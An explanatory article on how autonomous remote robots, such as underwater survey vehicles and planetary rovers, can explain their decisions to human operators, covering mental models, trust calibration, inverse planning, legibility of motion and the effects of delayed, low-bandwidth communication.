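# Explaining a remote robot's decisions to its human operator

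## What does an operator need to know about a remote robot?

A remote robot works where its operator, the person who sets its goals, monitors it and can step in, cannot see it directly. (Some studies say "supervisor" instead.) The operator knows about the robot only through data, images and messages. Such robots survey the seabed, inspect oil platforms and search disaster sites, and many now plan their own actions to reach the goals they are given. Explainable robotics is the study of how such robots can give people the reasons for their actions.

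*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample exchange with MIRIAM, a chat interface for operators of autonomous underwater vehicles. The operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence: the vehicle may be performing a GPS fix, or it may be heading to its safe depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM confirms the GPS fix with high confidence. Its answer to a further question is that the fix comes at the start of a survey and should improve the quality of the survey data.

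Satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so it has to surface to get an exact position. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes the usual sequence, in which the vehicle interrupts its task, surfaces, waits for a new position and then resumes.

The operator in the exchange already knew what the vehicle was doing but not why, and so could not predict what it would do next. A vehicle that needs a GPS fix will go all the way up, wait and dive again, while one heading for its safe depth will level off at 5 metres and travel on. Until then, the two spirals look the same. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues give another example in which the spiral does turn out to be a move to safe depth, on a leg of the mission where a rule forbids GPS fixes. An operator who had learned from the earlier case that spiralling up means a GPS fix would misread this one.

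A year later, Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) retold the exchange as one question and one reply, which gave the GPS fix as the reason. This shorter version omits the period when even the interface could not determine which reason was right, which is when a worried operator has to decide whether to interfere. Both versions are demonstrations of an interface, so they illustrate the problem but provide no evidence of how often it occurs at sea.

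### From steering to supervising

Hastie and colleagues point out that people have traditionally worked in dangerous or unreachable places by driving robots remotely. An operator with a joystick may have a poor view, but seldom wonders why the robot turned left, because the operator turned it. With an autonomous robot, the operator gives an instruction such as "inspect the north tower" and planning software decides how to carry it out, so the reason for a turn lies in the software. The operator still oversees the work, adjusts settings, corrects poor behaviour and sometimes takes partial control.

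*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes how operators work with vehicles that run Neptune, SeeByte's autonomy system. The operator first defines a set of objectives, such as an area to survey or a suspected unexploded mine to revisit. Neptune calculates a provisional track for each vehicle and draws it on a map. The operator accepts the tracks or moves objectives from one vehicle to another, then uploads the plan and releases the vehicles. The plan can still change after that, because currents shift or a sensor picks up a new point of interest, which becomes a new objective. A vehicle may leave its track at any time to do something else. A vehicle that has left its track may therefore be working as designed, or it may have a fault. The line on the map looks much the same in either case, and an operator who wrongly assumes a fault may call off a mission that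 was going well.

An operator has more to keep track of when several vehicles are in the water. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) shows a mission with two vehicles and four objectives, and warns that operators of complex missions may not be familiar with every machine's capabilities and likely behaviour. In *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (2020), Singh, Baranwal and colleagues say that a supervisor's basic need is to be sure the robots are carrying out the intended plan.

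Underwater survey is one of several settings. Hastie and colleagues work on teams of robots that would inspect and service offshore oil and gas platforms and wind farms, and they also mention search and rescue and defence. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) adds space exploration, and describes a debriefing after a robot returns from exploring. The human supervisor wants to know which alternatives the robot considered, what it did and why, and where events departed from the plan. The review also covers self-driving vehicles, which count as remote robots when the person supervising them is in a control room and not in the car. The time an operator has varies widely between these jobs. In one of the MIRIAM samples, the vehicle is about fifteen minutes from completing its objective, which leaves time for a conversation, while the supervisor of a car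 stopped in a junction may have a few seconds.

### What counts as understanding a robot

In *Understandable robots*, Hellström and Bensch (2018) concluded that to understand a robot, a person needs to know about its desires, knowledge, beliefs, emotions, perceptions, capabilities and limitations as well as its intentions. They call all of these together the robot's state of mind. By their definition, one agent understands another to the extent that it knows enough of the other's state of mind to interact with it successfully.

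Most of the list is easy to fill in for the spiralling vehicle. Its goal is to complete the survey, and its present intention is to surface. Its estimate of its own position serves as a belief, and its depth reading is a perception. Its limits are that it can physically obtain a GPS position only at the surface, and that the rules forbid it from trying on some legs of the mission. Emotions can be left out for a machine like this.

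A belief, in this usage, is a stored estimate that affects what the vehicle does, and an intention is the step it has selected from its plan. Such everyday words don't imply that the vehicle is conscious, but they are useful because they distinguish things that an operator would handle differently. In an example from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a rover sets out from waypoint A for waypoint B but goes to waypoint C instead, and its operator asks why. The answer consists of a belief (there is an obstacle on the way to B) and a rule (the rover must not collide with obstacles). The belief may be false, since a shadow or a bad sensor reading could have produced it, in which case the rover has acted sensibly on wrong information. The paper suggests showing the operator an image of the supposed obstacle along with the answer, so that the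 operator can check.

The definition's phrase about successful interaction ties understanding to a task, so how much an operator must know about a robot depends on the task. An operator deciding whether to abort a survey needs to know that the vehicle is climbing to get a GPS fix and that the survey will then begin or resume, but can do without the details of how the vehicle steers. An engineer looking for a fault in the steering needs those details.

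Hellström and Bensch also express the idea in symbols. Let $M_R$ be the robot's state of mind and $m_R$ the person's model of it. The mismatch is $|M_R - m_R|$, and a robot becomes easier to understand as the mismatch shrinks. Beliefs and goals can't literally be subtracted, and Hellström and Bensch give no general method for estimating the mismatch, which they leave as a design question for each application. *Enhancing robot understandability*, a preprint on estimating this mismatch, offers some early support for the idea. In its exploratory study, 36 participants interacted with a robot, and the interactions were more efficient and successful when the mismatch was smaller.

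In this model the robot can act to close the gap. To do so, it needs some version of theory of mind, the human ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. The standard example is a driverless car approaching a pedestrian. The car is not going to slow down, but the pedestrian steps into the road, so the car's software infers that the pedestrian expects it to brake. The car then sounds its horn and flashes its lights. Hellström and Bensch call this a communicative action, which is an action meant to increase another agent's knowledge of the first agent's state of mind.

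The example depends on the car being able to see the pedestrian. An underwater vehicle cannot see its operator, so it cannot detect confusion from a step or a frown. Unless the operator types a question, the system may have very little evidence that they are confused.

State-of-mind opacity means that an operator cannot tell what the robot's state of mind is. This was at least partly true of the operator in the MIRIAM exchange until the second reply.

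### What goes on at the operator's end

The person's model of the robot, $m_R$ in the notation above, is what psychologists call a mental model, a working picture of what a system does and how it works. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) separates these two kinds of knowledge. For example, an operator may know that the vehicle surfaces to get a position fix before a survey without knowing how the software decides that a fix is due. People can also be wrong about how good their model is, so *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of a user's model and the user's sense of understanding as separate quantities that may diverge.

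Situation awareness is narrower and more immediate than a mental model. Robb and colleagues use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three parts: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen soon. These roughly match the questions in the spiral example. The operator perceives that the vehicle is climbing, comprehends that it is trying to get a GPS fix and projects that it will dive again. The operator has to rebuild situation awareness constantly, and a good mental model, which carries over from one mission to the next, makes this quicker.

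Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator expresses trust by reporting high confidence in the vehicle, and relies on it by leaving it alone while watching it spiral. An operator who distrusts the vehicle may still leave it alone because the link is down or someone senior said to.

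An operator's trust in a robot can exceed the robot's trustworthiness or fall short of it. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines trustworthiness as the reliability, safety and capacities that would make trust well placed. *Explainable artificial agents* (Papagni, 2022) describes calibrated trust as not too much and not too little, which in practice means trusting the robot as much as its reliability in each situation warrants. An operator with calibrated trust lets the vehicle finish its spiral if it is getting a GPS fix, but steps in if a failed depth sensor is the cause. Knowing the robot's reasons can help the operator tell these cases apart.

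### Explaining an action and explaining a label

Much of the research on explainable AI deals with a different kind of question, namely which parts of an input led a machine-learning system to its output. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, call this data-driven explanation. Their example is a neural network that labels a tomato as a dog. Goal-driven explanation concerns an agent that acts over time to achieve something, and it refers to the agent's goals, beliefs and options.

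Suppose an underwater vehicle runs a classifier on its sonar images, and the classifier labels a shape on the seabed as a mine. The vehicle then leaves its survey and circles back. A data-driven explanation would mark the part of the image that produced the label, but it would not explain why the vehicle turned back. To understand that, the operator needs to know that the vehicle has an objective to revisit suspected mines, that it has recorded one, and that revisiting takes priority over the rest of the survey.

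Real robots mix the two. The rover's detour began with a sensor reading that its software interpreted as an obstacle. If that interpretation was wrong, an account of the rover's goals and rules will be coherent but miss the fault. Sado and colleagues therefore review explanations of a robot's perception alongside explanations of its plans and goals. An operator usually needs the goal-driven answer first, because the question is about something the robot did, and needs the data-driven answer when doubting the robot's perception.

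Either kind of explanation must pass through three stages, which Anjomshoae and colleagues adopt from earlier work. Generation produces the reason, communication determines which part of it to present and how, and reception is the person's understanding of what is presented. In the MIRIAM exchange, generation means checking the vehicle's current status and history against an expert's model of its behaviour. Communication includes the decisions to list two reasons, add confidence labels and put the text in a chat window beside the map. Reception is what the operator believes about the vehicle after reading the explanation.

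An explanation can fail at any of these stages. The system can give a reason that did not cause the behaviour, or bury the right reason in detail. An operator can read a correct and concise message and still expect the wrong thing next. Success at one stage is no evidence of success at another, which matters when reading the research. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on explainable agents and robots published up to 2018, and found that a considerable portion were conceptual, lacked an evaluation or dealt with fairly simple scenarios. A system that produces fluent reasons has passed the first stage at most, and may not have passed it, since those reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

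### Three claims about remote robots

People who build explanation systems for remote robots tend to justify them by claiming that people cannot readily infer a robot's intentions, that distance makes this harder, and that people trust remote robots less than nearby ones.

Each is plausible, but the kind of evidence differs. Experiments have tested inference directly. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), for example, found in *Do You See what I See?* that people have trouble keeping track of what a robot knows when its senses may differ from theirs. Anjomshoae and colleagues add that users who receive no explanation tend to make one up. The case for distance rests on the information that a low-bandwidth, intermittent link fails to carry. Hastie and colleagues observe that supervisors of underwater robots in particular can often explain what the robot is doing in more than one way.

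Both Chiyah Garcia and colleagues and Hastie and colleagues state as established fact, in their opening pages, that people trust remote robots less. Both cite a 2008 experiment that compared a robot in the room with a person to a robot on a screen. It is unclear whether that result carries over to an operator supervising a machine on the seabed. Even if it does, it doesn't follow that operators should trust their robots more, since somewhat lower trust may be warranted for a vehicle that nobody can see or reach.

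## Why do people misread what a robot intends?

People infer one another's intentions with little effort, but they have trouble inferring a robot's. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker may conclude that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is off on her next errand. The onlooker can't see her goal, so they infer one through theory of mind, by working out what she might want and believe that would make running back sensible.

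The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance treats something as having beliefs and desires, and expects it to pursue its desires efficiently, given its beliefs. Someone who searches an empty drawer for their keys is acting rationally if they believe the keys are in there. An observer who knows the drawer is empty has to keep that knowledge separate from the other person's belief to predict the search.

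Liu and Spelke (2016) note that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires to others and assume that people plan their actions to get the best result. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months expected even flat shapes on a screen to take an efficient route to a goal.

People do this with robots as well as shapes, and Anjomshoae and colleagues describe the intentional stance towards robots as a general human tendency. In *Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST) for Robot's Behaviour Legibility*, Rossi, Coppola and colleagues review studies in which people attributed mental states more readily to robots that looked human or moved at roughly human speed. People were also more willing to follow a robot's gaze when they thought a person was controlling its eyes. Operators may still attribute intentions to an underwater vehicle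 without eyes, since infants do so with shapes that have none.

### Working back from the action to the goal

Baker and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They start with planning in the forward direction. An agent has a goal, a set of possible moves and a cost for each move, and it tends to choose moves that reach the goal cheaply. It does so only most of the time, because real agents dither and make mistakes, and a parameter in the model sets how often. The observer then runs this planning in reverse, which is why the method is called inverse planning:

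$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\times P(\text{goal})$$

The last term, the prior, is how likely the goal was before the agent moved. The term before it, the likelihood, is how likely these actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. In the full version, every term also depends on the environment, since a detour makes sense if a wall is in the way.

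To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, seen from above. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the dot's way. The researchers told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals, and that aliens could pass through gaps but not through walls. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

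When the wall was solid, a dot going round it could have been heading for either A or B, and participants rated the two about equally likely until the dot had cleared the wall and moved towards one of them. When the wall had a gap, their ratings changed much earlier. Participants who saw the dot pass the gap and take the long way round quickly rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have taken the short cut. An inverse-planning model in which goals usually stay the same but occasionally change matched their ratings best. It did better than a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards.

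The participants could see the whole maze and the dot's path so far, they knew the three possible goals, and the experimenters had told them how dots move. Robot operators often have to guess some of this information.

### The spiralling vehicle in numbers

The same arithmetic applies to the underwater vehicle that spirals upwards while its operator wonders why. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 ascents are routine, 10 follow a navigation fault, and the two kinds look exactly alike. The likelihood of what the operator sees is then the same under both explanations, so even after the operator carefully watches the entire climb, the odds remain 90 to 10 in favour of a routine ascent.

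Now suppose that 80% of routine ascents begin at the edge of the survey area, where a position fix is due, but only 20% of faulty ascents begin there. Starting at the edge is then a cue that appears in 72 of the 90 routine ascents and 2 of the 10 faulty ones.

| Where the climb begins | Routine | After a fault | Share that is routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| At the edge of the survey area | 72 | 2 | 97% |
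| Somewhere else | 18 | 8 | 69% |

An operator who sees the cue can be about 97% sure that the ascent is routine. If the ascent begins somewhere else, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to 31%. A routine ascent is still more likely, so it makes sense for the operator to query the vehicle before aborting.

An operator can reason perfectly and still misjudge a robot if they start from the wrong figures. Suppose the operator believes the cue is rare among faulty ascents, when in fact 80% of those also begin at the edge of the survey area. The cue is then uninformative and the chance of a fault is still 10%, but the operator will put it below 3%. People learn such figures about other people from long acquaintance and from being people themselves, whereas an operator can estimate a robot's only from past missions, any training, and guesswork.

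### One action, several goals and beliefs

Baker and colleagues assumed that their dots could see the whole maze, so a dot's beliefs about the maze were always correct and only its goal was unknown. They sketched a fuller version, in which beliefs depend on what the agent can perceive, but left building it for later. An operator needs the fuller version, because a robot's beliefs may be wrong. If goals and beliefs are independent of each other, the calculation becomes:

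$$P(\text{goal},\text{belief}\mid\text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal},\text{belief})\times P(\text{goal})\times P(\text{belief})$$

The observer now has to compare pairs of goals and beliefs. The rover that was heading for waypoint B and went to C instead may still have B as its goal and believe that an obstacle blocks the way. It may have a new goal, C, and no belief about obstacles. Or its estimate of its own position may be wrong, so that it is driving to C believing that C is B. All three pairs make the drive to C about equally likely, but the operator should check the camera image in the first case, the list of goals in the second and the navigation in the third.

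Waiting helps if the pairs predict different behavior later. A rover that is avoiding an obstacle should carry on from C to B, while one that thinks it has arrived will stop at C. But a rover whose new goal is C will also stop there, so if the rover stops, two of the three explanations remain.

An observer can usually assume that another person standing in the same place sees roughly the same things. The observer can then treat the person's beliefs as known and infer only their goal. This assumption is much less safe with a robot.

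### What can the robot see?

*The Perceptual Belief Problem* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2021) named this difficulty. A perceptual belief is what a robot believes, rightly or wrongly, about its surroundings based on its sensors. Most people who interact with robots do not understand how those sensors work, so Thellman and Ziemke argue that they cannot reliably judge what a robot knows. For example, a robot that measures distance with a laser may miss a glass door that is obvious to a person, while sonar can detect a shape in water too murky for a person to see through.

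Their experiments a year earlier, with 155 participants, adapted the false-belief test, which psychologists use to test whether someone can distinguish another person's mistaken belief from what they themselves know. In a video, a humanoid robot faces two baskets, and someone puts a ball in one of them. A curtain then blocks the robot's view, and the ball moves silently to the other basket. When asked where the ball is, the robot points to a basket. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the participant looked at just before it pointed, which indicated the basket they expected it to choose.

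With a blackout curtain, Thellman and Ziemke found that 11 of 13 participants looked towards the basket where the ball had been. They assumed that the robot, like a person, could not see through the curtain. With a transparent shower curtain, 4 of 10 looked towards the old basket and 6 towards the new one, which is no better than chance, although any of them could have said whether a person can see through a shower curtain. Each condition had 30 participants, but most made no usable eye movement, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency either way.

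In another version, the baskets made distinctive noises, so a person behind the curtain could have followed the ball by ear. All eight participants with usable eye movements looked towards the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke take this to mean that participants assumed the robot had human-like hearing. But under their own design, looking towards the arm they report would mean the opposite, so this result is best set aside until the discrepancy is resolved.

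The remaining experiments tested two remedies. In one, participants repeatedly watched a robot whose sight was the opposite of a human's. It either pointed correctly despite the blackout curtain or failed despite the transparent one. Over five trials, 26%, 64%, 73%, 75% and 69% of predictions were correct. Most of the improvement came after a single observation, and about three in ten predictions were still wrong after four.

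The other remedy was to tell people what the robot could sense. Before each video, a new group read a sentence saying, for instance, that the robot could see through things that are opaque to humans. Their predictions were correct 63% of the time, against 44% for a group that received no information. The difference was not statistically significant overall, although it was for the blackout curtain alone. With only 74 usable predictions between the two groups, the test was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Still, the result suggests that people may read a correct statement about a robot's senses and fail to use it when predicting what the robot will do.

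To learn by watching a robot, people must be able to tell when it gets something wrong. These participants could do so because they could see where the ball really was. An operator who knows the scene only through the robot's own sensors often cannot detect such mistakes.

### A route that no person would choose

A person may know a robot's goal and everything it perceives and still not expect the route it takes. Rossi and colleagues cite earlier work which concluded that people also need a sense of the trade-offs behind a robot's choices. For example, a vehicle programmed to save its battery may take a curved route to use a current where a person would have gone straight. An operator who assumes that the shortest route is the sensible one will mistake the curve for a change of goal or a fault.

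Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that legibility and predictability, which robot designers had tended to treat as one property, can conflict. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write carefully when others have to read it, but nobody expects them to write that way in a private diary.

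The movement people expect from a robot can conflict with the movement that reveals its goal early. When a robot hand reaches for one of two bottles standing side by side, people expect it to go straight to that bottle, but for much of the way a straight reach could be aimed at either one. If the hand first swings out to the side, away from the other bottle, an observer can tell early which one it is reaching for, even though the movement is less predictable.

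Dragan and Srinivasa use the same reversed planning as Baker and colleagues. The observer is assumed to expect movements that keep some cost low, such as the length of the path. Their formula compares all the ways of completing a movement. A simplified version keeps only the cheapest:

$$P(\text{path so far}\mid G) \propto e^{-d_G}$$

Here $d_G$ is the detour, the extra cost of reaching goal $G$ this way compared with the lowest-cost path from the start. In an invented example, both bottles are equally likely at the outset. Partway along the straight reach, the detour is 0 for the right-hand bottle and 0.1 for the left-hand one, so the right-hand bottle is only about 52% likely. On the curved reach, the detours are 0.1 and 1.0, and the right-hand bottle is about 71% likely. By curving its reach, the robot gives up a little efficiency to make its goal clearer.

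To test this, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of three characters: a moving dot, a two-armed mobile robot named HERB, and a human. Some participants imagined and drew the movement they expected, then rated on a seven-point scale how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored more points the earlier they were right. The predictable movements matched expectations better than the legible ones, by 0.8 points on average. For early recognition, participants scored 6.75 with the legible movements and 5.73 with the predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

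The first result did not hold for HERB. People found its direct reach no more predictable than the curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people with no technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. The second also expected it to come from the side, but because a robot would be more careful than a human. The third pictured two straight segments, since HERB would probably move one joint at a time. The fourth expected a grasp from above, and the fifth thought HERB would push against the other object for support.

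Five people are too few to show how widely such expectations vary, but they do show what goes wrong in the calculation. Each had a different idea of what was efficient for HERB, so the same movement would have been evidence of something different to each. By contrast, most people drew a straight line for the human character.

A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. In a further experiment, with 297 usable responses, people recognised the goal better as the movement became more exaggerated, but only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa then stopped the video halfway for another 90 people and asked them to name the goal. Those who saw the most exaggerated movement were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think that the robot was going for neither object. They had added a goal that was not on the list, as people do when none of the goals they know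 of explains what they see.

These experiments all used slowed-down videos of short, simple movements towards one of two visible objects. They did not test whether an autonomous vehicle could make its destination clear on a map by exaggerating a turn. This could work in principle, but only if the operator received enough of the track to notice the exaggeration.

### Beliefs about beliefs

People sometimes assume that a robot has beliefs about other people's minds as well as about its surroundings. A first-order belief is about the world, such as "the ball is under the red cup." A second-order belief is about someone else's state of mind, such as "this person is trying to fool me." Thellman and de Graaf (2023) argue in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs and have no working theory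 of mind.

In an online survey testing what people assume, 155 participants each watched a video in which a person distracts Pepper, a humanoid robot, and moves a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot is looking away. Of them, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. These viewers were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later exercise on dividing up resources.

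The link to the unfair offers is only a correlation. People who suspect that a robot knows about being tricked may already be warier of robots. Four in five viewers did not make the attribution, and Pepper has a face and a body that encourage it. An operator could still make a similar mistake with a machine that has neither. For example, an operator who thinks a vehicle is silent because it has decided not to bother them is assuming that it tracks how busy they are. Unless someone has programmed it to do this, the silence means only that it has nothing to send or that the message has not arrived.

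### Who is in control, and what can the robot do?

The experiments so far assumed that the robot was acting on its own. With many real robots that is also uncertain, so an observer may not know whose intentions to read. If someone is driving the robot by remote control, its recovery from a stumble reflects that person's skill and is little evidence of what the robot will do when left alone.

In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) measured how well the public can judge robots from demonstration videos. The study surveyed 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States in June and July 2025. Each participant watched 12 robot videos from a set of 20. After each video, they judged, among other things, whether a person was controlling the robot remotely, whether the robot could do the task outside a laboratory, and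 which of three increasingly difficult tasks it could manage. A treatment group saw the same videos with a short text that disclosed any remote control or computer-generated footage and pointed out the signs of it.

Without the text, people were right about remote control 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They did better on videos with remote control (64.7%) than on those without it (44.6%), which suggests that they leaned towards assuming a hidden human. If every wrong answer was the opposite verdict, they also saw remote control in about 55% of the videos without it. A verdict of remote control is then very weak evidence, since by Bayes' rule it raises a 50% probability of remote control only to about 54%.

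They were worse at judging what the robots could do. They correctly identified a robot's possible working environments 46.1% of the time and its range of tasks 27.9% of the time. Nakajima notes that guessing would have been more accurate on both questions. Overestimates made up 43.5% of answers about environments, which was most of the errors. They made up 35.0% of answers about tasks, while about 37% were wrong in some other way. The public's view of robots in this study was therefore generally inaccurate, but it was mainly too optimistic only about environments.

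The disclosures raised accuracy slightly, by 2.9 percentage points on remote control, 1.5 on environments and 1.2 on tasks. When participants later watched videos without disclosures, Nakajima could no longer detect the improvement on environments and tasks. Similarly, in Thellman and Ziemke's experiment, a sentence about a robot's senses had less effect than one might hope.

These participants were members of the public who saw short clips of unfamiliar robots. All the real footage came from the institute where Nakajima worked, so that the correct answers would be known. An operator who has worked with one vehicle for years knows far more, including whether anyone is driving it. A new operator who knows a machine mainly from its demonstration videos may start out much closer to these viewers.

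### When watching is enough

Still, people often read robots correctly. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, participants read even the less legible movements with accuracy well above chance, and Thellman and Ziemke's participants learned most of what they needed from one surprise. In *Explanation through behavior*, Belkaid proposes building on this ability. If a robot's visible behaviour gives enough insight into its hidden processes, people could understand it with the same brain mechanisms they use to understand one another. That would spare a busy operator from reading an explanation of every turn.

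Rossi and colleagues developed a way to measure how well people understand what a robot intends. They cut videos of robots at work into clips, shuffled them, and asked 86 volunteers to put the clips back in order and say what the robot intended and what it would do next. The robots did jobs such as pouring a drink, folding a cloth and putting a toy in a drawer. The volunteers did equally well whether or not a person took part in the scene. The paper contradicts itself on whether added explanations helped. The abstract reports better performance for humanoid robots with explanations, but the introduction reports it for humanoid robots without them.

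When observers read a robot's intent correctly, they know its possible goals and can see the objects that matter, and the robot takes a route that a person would find sensible. A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles usually meets these conditions, as does a vehicle running straight between marked waypoints in open water. The spiralling vehicle does not, because its climb has several possible explanations even when the display shows it clearly.

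Talking about robots in terms of beliefs and desires can work well under similar limits. "The rover thinks there's a rock in the way" is short, and an operator can infer from it that the rover will go round, and that it would have gone straight on if the sensor reading had been different. Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain their actions in this language, because people already use it to explain behaviour and prefer explanations that fit it. It serves an operator well as long as each word stands for something in the software. It misleads when the operator also assumes human abilities, for example that a rover which "thinks" there is a rock can also recognise that it is only a shadow.

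The words also have to be specific. Thellman and de Graaf observe that saying the agent had some desire the action might satisfy does not explain the action, because the listener needs to know which desire produced it. "The vehicle wants to surface" only describes the climb again, while "It wants a position fix before it starts the survey" gives the reason for it, so the operator can work out what comes next.

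## What does an operator lose when the robot is out of sight?

In experiments where people read a robot's intentions correctly, they had a clear view of it. An operator whose robot is a kilometre away under the sea, or on another planet, may see only a symbol on a map, a few readings and a message the vehicle sent some time ago.

### A dot on a map

*Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) argues that a remote robot's appearance can't hint at its capabilities, because the operator typically sees only a moving dot on a screen. A person standing beside a robot with an arm and caterpillar tracks can guess that it picks things up and copes with rubble. In the paper's example, an emergency on an offshore platform needs a ground robot with a camera to inspect the area, a heavier one to put out the fire and a drone to photograph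 the damage. The operator could see all three as similar dots on a map.

The design researcher Donald Norman observed that designers don't talk to users directly. They convey their mental model only through the system, which users interpret as best they can. Users of a remote robot have little to interpret.

The operator also sees less of the robot's movement. Suppose the spiralling vehicle climbs from a depth of 40 metres at half a metre per second and reports its position once a minute. The climb takes 80 seconds, so the operator receives only one or two points from it. Software may join the points with a line, but the line won't show the turns between them, which might have revealed something about the vehicle's goal.

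The 2020 paper is a short argument with no new data, and its evidence on mental models comes from the group's earlier study, *Explainable Autonomy*. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues recruited 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles. Each watched three videos of a mission on a map, beside a chat window in which the system explained what the vehicle was doing. There were three styles of explanation, and seven people saw each style. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had increased their understanding.

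| Style of explanation | Understanding of how the vehicles work | Understanding of what they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Several brief reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 |

The brief style scored significantly higher than the other two. But everyone in the study saw a map and received explanations, so it compares ways of explaining a dot's behaviour and can't show how much understanding operators lose by seeing only a dot. The scores are also only participants' own opinions of how well they understood. These participants were experts who had rated their knowledge of such vehicles above 6 out of 7 beforehand, whereas the main concern in the 2020 paper is novices. Neither paper tested the loss directly by showing the same behaviour to one group as a dot and to another in full view, then checking what each group had understood.

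### The missing surroundings

Anyone who can see a boulder knows why a rover has just swerved around it. But if the rover's only camera points forwards, a remote operator may see open ground by the time the picture arrives. An underwater vehicle that points away from its line of travel may be correcting for a current, but the map may not show it.

For *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen observed people working with a remote autonomous explorer. They studied grounding, the process by which partners reach an accurate, shared understanding, in this case of the robot's context, plans and actions. Their earlier paper, *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2006), reports that a science team made errors both in commanding a rover and in interpreting the data it returned. Field observations like these show that such errors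 happen in real work, but they don't show how many a team standing beside the rover would have avoided.

According to the thesis *Robot-Proxy Grounding*, users need a complex mental model of the robot to write intricate plans for it, but the data they get back may not be enough to build one. The robot also lacks the users' specialised knowledge, so it cannot ensure that its response to an unexpected event fits their goals. A geologist walking beside a rover could correct it on the spot.

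### How old is the information?

Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so underwater vehicles communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili (2019), in *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles*, note that the modems at each end add a processing delay. The links also carry little data. The link in *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2019) peaks at about 10 kilobits per second over one kilometre, and a surface vehicle follows directly above the underwater robot to make the best use of the link.

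At that rate, ignoring errors and overheads, a one-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to arrive, while a sentence of 100 characters takes less than a tenth of a second. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* describes how poor conditions also often interrupt contact, leaving operators unsure of a vehicle's current status and safety. Its solution is to relay messages through other vehicles.

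Radio works well in space, but the long distances delay messages. *Worth the Wait* (Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues, 2023) gives a round trip of 6 to 40 minutes between Earth and Mars, so a rover's report is 3 to 20 minutes old when it arrives. Data capacity is a problem in space too, and the paper mentions that contact with the International Space Station already drops out at times.

How far a vehicle has travelled since its last report depends on its speed and on the report's age:

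$$d = v\left(t_m + \frac{r}{c} + w\right)$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $t_m$ is the modems' processing time, $r$ is the distance to the operator, $c$ is the signal's speed and $w$ is the time since the report arrived. Suppose that an underwater vehicle one kilometre away travels at 1.5 metres per second and reports once a minute, and that processing takes two seconds.

| Moment | Age of the last report | Distance travelled since |
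|---|---|---|
| A report has just arrived | 2.7 s | 4 m |
| Just before the next one arrives | 62.7 s | 94 m |
| A minute later, if that one is lost | 122.7 s | 184 m |

The sound's travel time accounts for only one metre of each distance. Most of the error builds up while the operator waits for the next report, so more frequent or more reliable reports would help far more than a faster signal. After one lost report, a vehicle that may have turned could be anywhere in a circle covering more than 10 hectares. The operator can narrow this down by assuming that the vehicle has kept to its plan, but that assumption is often in doubt.

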